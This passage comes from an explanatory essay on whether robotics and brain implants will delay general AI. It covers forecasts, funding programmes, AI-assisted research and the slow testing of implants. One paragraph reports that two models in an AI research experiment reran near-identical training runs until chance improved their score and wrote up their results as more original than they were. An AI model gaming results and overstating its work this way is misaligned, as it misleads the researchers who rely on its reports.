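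Sanders thought existing robots were not good enough for most human jobs, even if a human-level mind controlled them. His evidence was that employers rarely use remote-controlled robots, although many people would operate one for very low pay. This is a clever test because it holds intelligence constant and varies only the body. But remote operators also face delays, poor views and little sense of touch, so they may do worse than an equally intelligent AI connected directly to the robot.

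Several readers called the calculation an example of the "multiple-stage fallacy". Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, uses this term for listing so many stages that almost any outcome seems improbable. One reader defended the method, saying that businesses use it successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will buy something. But a business can measure what share of visitors completes each stage, while researchers can't observe many civilizations trying to build AGI.

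The list is also lopsided, with five ways for events to slow AI down but no separate steps for events that might speed it up. One commenter suggested that even a war could speed AI up and, when Sanders asked for rough odds, guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had perhaps a 20 per cent chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. Christiano disagreed most with another omission, the possibility that AI would automate research and speed up everything else, including work on robots.

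The forecast can't be scored until 2043, but some of its steps have become easier to judge. By early 2026 a humanoid cost as little as $13,500, so robots were becoming cheap before they became capable. Algorithms have advanced a great deal since 2023, which makes the forecast's estimate of 60 per cent for the first step look low. However, no system could do nearly all human work for $25 an hour in late 2026. Sanders has also put the chance at 3 per cent by 2053, as a rough guess, and 41 per cent by 2100, so his scepticism is mainly about the next two decades.

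### How much later is AGI with a robot?

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has two questions about general AI, only one of which requires a robot. The other, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old Atari game. In a Turing test, judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. The question describes these tasks as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human" (Metaculus, 2023).

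Matthew Barnett (2020) set a harder challenge in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI must pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, answer exam questions in many subjects and solve programming problems. When connected to suitable robotic hardware, it must also assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari by following instructions. A single success is enough, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

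| When forecast | Median without a robot | Median with a robot | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 | About 6 years |
| Between July and October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | About 3 years |

The gap halved in about a year because the forecast date with a robot moved almost three years closer, while the other date hardly changed. In a Metaculus forecast from mid-November 2026 or later, the date with a robot had moved again, to 15 April 2030.

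The harder question also has a much tougher Turing test, which could account for some or all of the roughly three-year gap between the forecasts, so the gap doesn't show how much time forecasters expect robotics to add. Forecasters were also very uncertain. In the later forecast, which includes a robot, the middle half of the probability ran from March 2028 to October 2036, a range almost three times as wide as the gap.

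The easier question is also an odd baseline. AI systems that prove famous theorems should have little trouble with a school mathematics exam, so the remaining uncertainty may mostly be about whether anyone will run the exact tests on a single system and persuade the judges to accept the result.

Building one model car also doesn't show that a robot is useful, because it would test fine manipulation and following instructions, but not reliability, speed or transfer to new homes. A company could practise on similar kits for months and announce its one success. The question's page lists factors that forecasters think could change the date, including funding, computing power, regulation and a war over Taiwan. The list doesn't include robot hands, touch or training data for robots.

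Metaculus could measure the effect of robotics more directly by asking how many months will pass between the first AI that meets all the other requirements and the first that also builds the car. The answer might be zero if a robot can build the car before any AI passes the harder Turing test.

### What funders choose to pay for

Funders have to decide which problems are worth attacking now. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has allocated £57 million to its Robot Dexterity programme, which aims to improve robot hardware, such as hands, sensors and actuators. ARIA argues that robot bodies have not kept up with AI software. Rivière and Denain, by contrast, named transfer as the main bottleneck.

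These views can be reconciled. Transfer may be what limits robots most, but private companies are already spending heavily on it. Venture capitalists put nearly $12 billion into humanoid start-ups in 11 months of 2026, more than 100 times ARIA's budget for dexterity. A public agency can reasonably choose a somewhat smaller problem that investors have neglected.

ARIA has also allocated £69 million to Precisely Interfacing with the Human Brain, a programme to develop better treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders. The funding suggests that ARIA considers existing tools too crude for many patients. It gives little information about augmentation, because a device could treat depression well without helping anyone think faster.

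Convergent Research, a US non-profit that sets up teams to build scientific tools, published its Gap Map in 2025. The map lists obstacles in many fields of science and links them to "foundational capabilities", such as instruments or datasets, that might remove them. This is more practical than a predicted date for AGI, because a team can build a missing instrument. But the map's entries don't include probabilities of success.

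Funders' lists are also a biased sample of hard problems. A funder wants projects that might succeed within a few years, so it may leave out a problem that nobody knows how to start on. It may also leave out a problem because it is too easy or because someone else is paying for it.

### How well have past predictions done?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Progress was underestimated most by the public and by superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he expected AI to score only 32 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

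Experts have also given very different odds for the same event. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at 81 per cent or higher, and another quarter put it at 30 per cent or lower. OpenAI's agents solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, the year after the survey.

Forecasts about robots have a different record from these forecasts, which were about software, mathematics and revenue. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person could do within 20 years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year, but Tesla did not open a small service until 2025.

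Researchers' forecasts about robots have been too early for some tasks and too late for others. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that a machine could fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022. In early 2026, robots could fold most T-shirts in a laboratory, but they still took several times as long as people on typical tasks. The same researchers gave even odds that a two-legged robot would beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres by about 2028. In April 2026, a humanoid robot beat the human record for the half-marathon, a much longer race.

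The errors are consistent with the difference between moving around and handling objects. But robots completed most of Holson's chores much sooner than he expected, so not every manipulation forecast is too optimistic. Holson, however, was predicting first successes, while the laundry forecast required human speed and quality. In 2018 Brooks predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and no product on sale by late 2026 had proved him wrong.

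Brain interfaces have tended to arrive later than predicted. In 2017 Musk estimated that people without disabilities would be able to use Neuralink's technology in eight to ten years. In 2019 he hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2020, but the first participant did not receive an implant until January 2024. By late 2026 the company's trials were still for people with serious medical conditions, and at most a year remained of the ten years in his original estimate.

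Facebook announced in 2017 that it was developing a way to type 100 words a minute from the brain without surgery, and hoped to have a system within a few years. It stopped developing its headset in 2021. Surgical implants reached 78 words a minute in 2023, so the target speed was more realistic than the plan to avoid surgery.

Famous failures are easier to remember than modest predictions that came true, so these examples can't show how often forecasts about robots and implants are wrong. They do suggest that correcting all forecasts in the same direction would be a mistake. Todd's results are a reason to expect faster progress in software than most forecasters do, but they don't justify making every predicted date for robot hands or brain implants earlier by the same amount.

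A better record would need many specific forecasts with clear scoring rules. Epoch AI's ratings of 14 robot tasks could be a starting point. Forecasters could predict which category each task will reach by February 2028, and Epoch AI could then repeat its assessment using the same definitions. For brain interfaces, forecasters could predict words per minute and error rates in everyday conversation, with separate forecasts for implants and non-surgical devices.

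## Will software-only AI solve these problems or be held back by them?

Capable robots and brain interfaces may be results of general AI rather than routes to it. A software system that could do research as well as people could design robot hands, train the models that control them and improve neural decoders. The blog Second Thoughts makes a strong version of this claim, predicting that very capable robots will arrive no more than a few years after AI takes over most office and research work. A reader asked how plausible that was, since industries that rely on physical labour produce more than a quarter of US output. The reply was that the prediction was an intuition, based partly on how quickly robots were already improving.

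### The research-first argument

Christiano gave a fuller argument for this order in 2023, in response to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, the forecast that multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. He argued that if physical tasks were extraordinarily hard, which he didn't believe, AI that automates research would become the most likely path to AGI, and it could then work on automating physical labour. On this view, the difficulty of robotics is a reason to expect software to come first, but only weak evidence that general AI will come late.

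He argues partly from learning speed. People can do research after about 20 years of experience, so an AI that learned the same way but ten times faster would need two. Physical practice would be slower but still manageable. If a robot needs 10,000 successive rounds of practice at a one-hour task, the practice takes 10,000 hours, or a little over a year, and thousands of robots can practice in each round.

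Sanders agreed that AI able to do AI research could speed up progress enormously, but he expected the need for real-world practice to hold it back. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could play millions of games because a computer can simulate the board exactly and tell who has won. Driverless-car companies can't simulate a city street exactly, and learning from real crashes is very expensive, so they pay for fleets of cars and people to supervise them. Sanders also struggled to imagine an AI becoming a great swimming instructor by practising on thousands of children. He thought the AI could get round this by first becoming excellent at AI research, then building a system that learns from far less practice.

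Sanders thought their main disagreement was about how quickly AI would improve itself, and Christiano agreed. Christiano also volunteered that in 2017 he had expected people in 10 to 20 US cities to be able to hail a driverless taxi by mid-2023. The actual number was 0 or 1. This is only one forecast, but it overestimated how fast the technology would spread, as Sanders would expect.

### Experiments that thinking can't shorten

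Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, ask how AI might go from human level to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they describe as more capable than large organizations of people. They discuss four pathways: more computing power, new kinds of AI, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI research. They also list seven possible obstacles:

- a shortage of good training data
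- costs and demand for resources that grow too fast
- limits to what neural networks can do
- research that gets harder as the easy discoveries run out
- an inability to form new concepts
- a lack of good tests for superhuman abilities
- deliberate slowdown, for example through regulation

They leave forecasts about robotics out of their analysis, but they mention physical experiments repeatedly. They are optimistic about the thinking part of research. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes years. A company with enough computers could start 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours, but they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

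Genewein and colleagues call one form of this problem the "Embodied Bottleneck". An AI could propose a new biological mechanism almost instantly, but checking it would take as long as the cells need to grow. The problem would be most serious if AI trained on human writing can't discover truly new concepts. They think a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to work out general relativity. If they are right, advanced AI may need to learn from raw observations and experiments. This would support part of the argument for embodiment, but telescopes and laboratory equipment could provide the data without a humanoid robot.

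The slow steps in a process limit how much faster it gets when the other steps speed up. This limit, known in computing as Amdahl's law, applies to laboratories too. Suppose a robotics team spends two days designing each experiment and three days running it. An AI that did the design work instantly would cut the cycle from five days to three, making the team only about 1.7 times as fast. To gain more, the AI would have to choose better experiments, replace some with simulations, or use more robots.

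Testing many robots at once can save a lot of time. To be 95 per cent confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 successes in a row, because a robot that failed exactly that often would manage such a run only 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At five minutes an attempt, this would take one robot 250 hours and a hundred robots two and a half hours. But adding robots doesn't shorten the wait to find out whether a rubber fingertip will crack after five years.

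### When could AI do without human workers?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much such delays matter. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they discuss "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that could maintain themselves and grow in number if every human died. Such systems would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so this is a much later milestone than AGI. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee thinks the chance of it arriving within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks it may never happen.

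Lee and Cotra disagree less about software. Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within 10 years. He expects the delay to come from robot bodies, which have poor hands, use a lot of energy and break down. Cotra thinks existing humanoids are of little use mainly because of their "brains". If so, better software could make thousands of existing machines useful at once.

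Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. When he saw them six years earlier, they worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects the reasons are maintenance and low profits. He expects that once a humanoid can do what people do, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones.

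Cotra asked whether one could extrapolate from a steady rise in production once robot bodies were good enough. Lee agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable then, but said repairs remain a separate problem. As an illustration, if factories make 10,000 good humanoids in the first year and double production every year, they will have made a million after about 7 years, 100 million after about 13 and a billion after about 17. But if each robot breaks down beyond repair after a week, it takes about 20 years to have 100 million in service, because factories must make 52 a year for each one in use.

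Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades, because much of what the workers know isn't written down. Cotra replied that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, and that a very capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

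But trial and error is slow in a chip factory. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, so ten successive attempts to fix a fault that appears only in finished chips would take two and a half years. Engineers can test many individual steps much faster, and an AI might need fewer attempts than they do. Still, the delay makes Cotra's first reply stronger than her second, because an AI trained alongside the existing workers would have little to rediscover.

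Lee and Cotra each also considered a way around the robot problem. Lee accepted that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra suggested superintelligent systems might skip humanoids and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thought a technology that different could take decades to develop.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

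The research-first argument depends on AI being able to do research, and by late 2026 AI could do a substantial part of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
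| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied by type of work, from 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models to 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

A success rate of 46 per cent doesn't make a researcher 46 per cent faster. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person does the whole task whenever the agent fails. The average time the person spends is:

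0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours

That is about 1.4 times as fast as working alone. At March's success rate of 23 per cent, the person would have been only 1.07 times as fast. If checking took an hour and a half, even the October agents would save no time.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method and found that checking can be slow. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with SDPO, a recent technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

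Sol achieved 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. Newer models that had probably read about SDPO in training still couldn't fully match it. They had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out.

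Other measurements are more favourable. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of an older model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. The experiment doesn't show how people would have done without either model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes another METR study, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although the study wasn't a controlled experiment.

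AI speeds up AI research, but people still supply much of the judgement. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the company's report criticized the agents' research judgement, and one had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas for long. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that a shortage of computing power or the need for real-world experiments could slow progress even if agents gain the creativity and judgement they lack.

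### AI in robotics and brain research

Software-only AI has helped robotics most where experiments can run on a computer. *Eureka* (Ma and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write rules for scoring a simulated robot's performance, then revise them based on the training results. These rules worked better than those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. A 2024 follow-up used this approach with a real robot dog, which learned to walk on a yoga ball. Both projects involved movement that simulators reproduce well.

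Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether AI helps people work with a physical robot. Eight employees with little robotics experience formed two teams and spent a day programming robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Much of its advantage came in connecting computers to the robot and its sensors. Because there was only one team in each group, much of the difference could be due to who was on each team.

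Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024) used AI to decide what real robots should try next. Over seven months it directed up to 20 robots at a time through 77,000 attempts at varied tasks, or about 360 a day. A language model can write 360 instructions in minutes, so the robots and their human supervisors limited the number of attempts per day.

Neural decoders are easier to improve through software work alone, because they can be trained on stored recordings. In a 2024 competition, entrants used the same recordings from one person's speech implant and cut the share of wrong words from about 10 per cent to under 6. People did the research, though the best entries used a large language model to combine the outputs of several decoders.

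Google's *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a system that automated more of this process. The system wrote and tested programs that forecast the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish's brain, and the best one beat all the published methods it was compared with. An AI could search for better speech decoders in the same way, although decoding intended words is a different task from forecasting neural activity. The AI would run short of data sooner, because new recordings require people with implants.

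### Sorting the subproblems

The table sorts the main subproblems of both routes by what each one needs most. Nearly all of them need some of everything, so the middle column is a judgement about what is scarcest.

| Subproblem | Main need | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Robot planning and speed | Thinking | Better, faster models can control existing robots |
| Seeing in clutter | Data | Robots have to learn from many crowded scenes |
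| Transfer and context | Data | Homes, objects and habits vary |
| Robot reliability | Data | Robots have to meet rare mistakes to learn to correct them |
| Hands and touch | Thinking, then elapsed time | Engineers need better designs and then have to wear them out |
| Robot energy use | Thinking, then manufacturing | Better batteries and motors have to go into production |
| Robot durability | Elapsed time | Some faults appear only after years of use |
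| Robot cost | Manufacturing | Prices fall as factories produce more |
| Decoding speech and movement | Thinking | Better programs can use existing recordings |
| Drifting brain signals | Data | Decoders have to learn how signals change over weeks |
| Heat from more electrodes | Thinking | Better chips could process signals with less power |
| Writing detailed sensations | Data | Only the user can report what a pulse feels like |
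| Scarring and implant lifetime | Elapsed time | The brain reacts to an implant over years |

Clever software can sometimes make a hardware problem less important. Robots in the Robot Olympics used cameras in place of touch sensors, and better software made up for the threads that Neuralink's first participant lost. These examples support the research-first side, since a problem that seems to require new hardware may only require a better idea.

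For some kinds of data, the main obstacle is the time it takes to collect them. Suppose a blind volunteer has an implant with 1,024 electrodes and takes ten seconds to describe what each pulse looks like. Testing every electrode once takes less than three hours, but testing all 523,776 pairs takes about 1,455 hours. An AI could learn to predict most of the results from a small sample, but it would still need the volunteer to check its predictions.

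### Why implants take years to test

Testing brain implants is the clearest example of a problem that needs elapsed time, because long-term effects can't be measured until patients have used the implants for years. NeuroPace makes an implant that detects the start of an epileptic seizure and stimulates the brain to stop it. The first human trial began in 2004, and US regulators approved the device in 2013. In the main trial, the median reduction in seizures was 44 per cent after one year. Nair and colleagues (2020) found a reduction of 75 per cent among patients who had used the device for nine years. Doctors adjusted the devices and medicines during that time, and patients who benefited least may have dropped out, so the implant doesn't explain all of the larger reduction.

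Recruiting more people gives a better estimate of common risks but can't reveal late ones. If 1,000 people use an implant for a year and none has a brain infection, researchers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent a year. If 100 people use it for ten years without an infection, the total is again 1,000 years of use and the estimate is the same. But only the longer trial could show that a seal starts to leak in the eighth year.

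Engineers can speed up part of this testing with heat. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C increase in temperature, so soaking a device in salt water at 67°C instead of 37°C ages some materials about eight times as fast. Ten years of wear would take about 15 months. Heat can't speed up tests of scarring, because brain cells would die at 67°C.

AI could still shorten the path to approval by designing better devices, so that fewer trials fail, and by spotting early signs of trouble. Regulators can also approve a device after a year or two and require the company to keep monitoring its users. That makes sense for people with severe paralysis. Healthy people would need stronger evidence of safety over decades, so time is a bigger obstacle to augmentation than to medical use.

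### What each side would expect by 2028

The most useful evidence is how quickly progress in software leads to better hardware. Both sides expect better software, so another famous proof by AI wouldn't settle the argument.

| Measure | If AI research solves the problems | If physical work holds AI back |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Clearly better designs appear every few months | New designs keep wearing out in the same places |
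| Humanoids | Production rises fast and repairs become rare | Fixed robots do most of the work, with people beside them |
| New chores | Robots learn delicate tasks from minutes of data | Delicate tasks still need hours of data and practice |
| Neural decoders | Errors fall steadily with existing implants | Gains level off until better electrodes arrive |
| Brain implants | Many more designs enter human trials | Few new designs get beyond animal tests |

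Cotra and Lee named some of these signs. Cotra would push back her predicted date for self-sufficient AI by the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated. She wants someone to plot the quality of robot hands and the production of humanoids over time, and to count the people the AI industry needs to keep running, which she guesses is tens of millions. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they weren't very good.

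Cotra and Lee would interpret progress in specialized robots differently. If fixed arms and driverless trucks took over much of the work in mines and chip factories, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficient AI. Lee expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest. If these robots advanced rapidly while there were still few humanoids, he would see that as a sign that people remained essential.

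In 2028 it may also be too early to judge the research-first argument. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by then. Even if it arrived on schedule, it would have had little time to design a robot hand and could not yet have tested whether the hand lasts five years.
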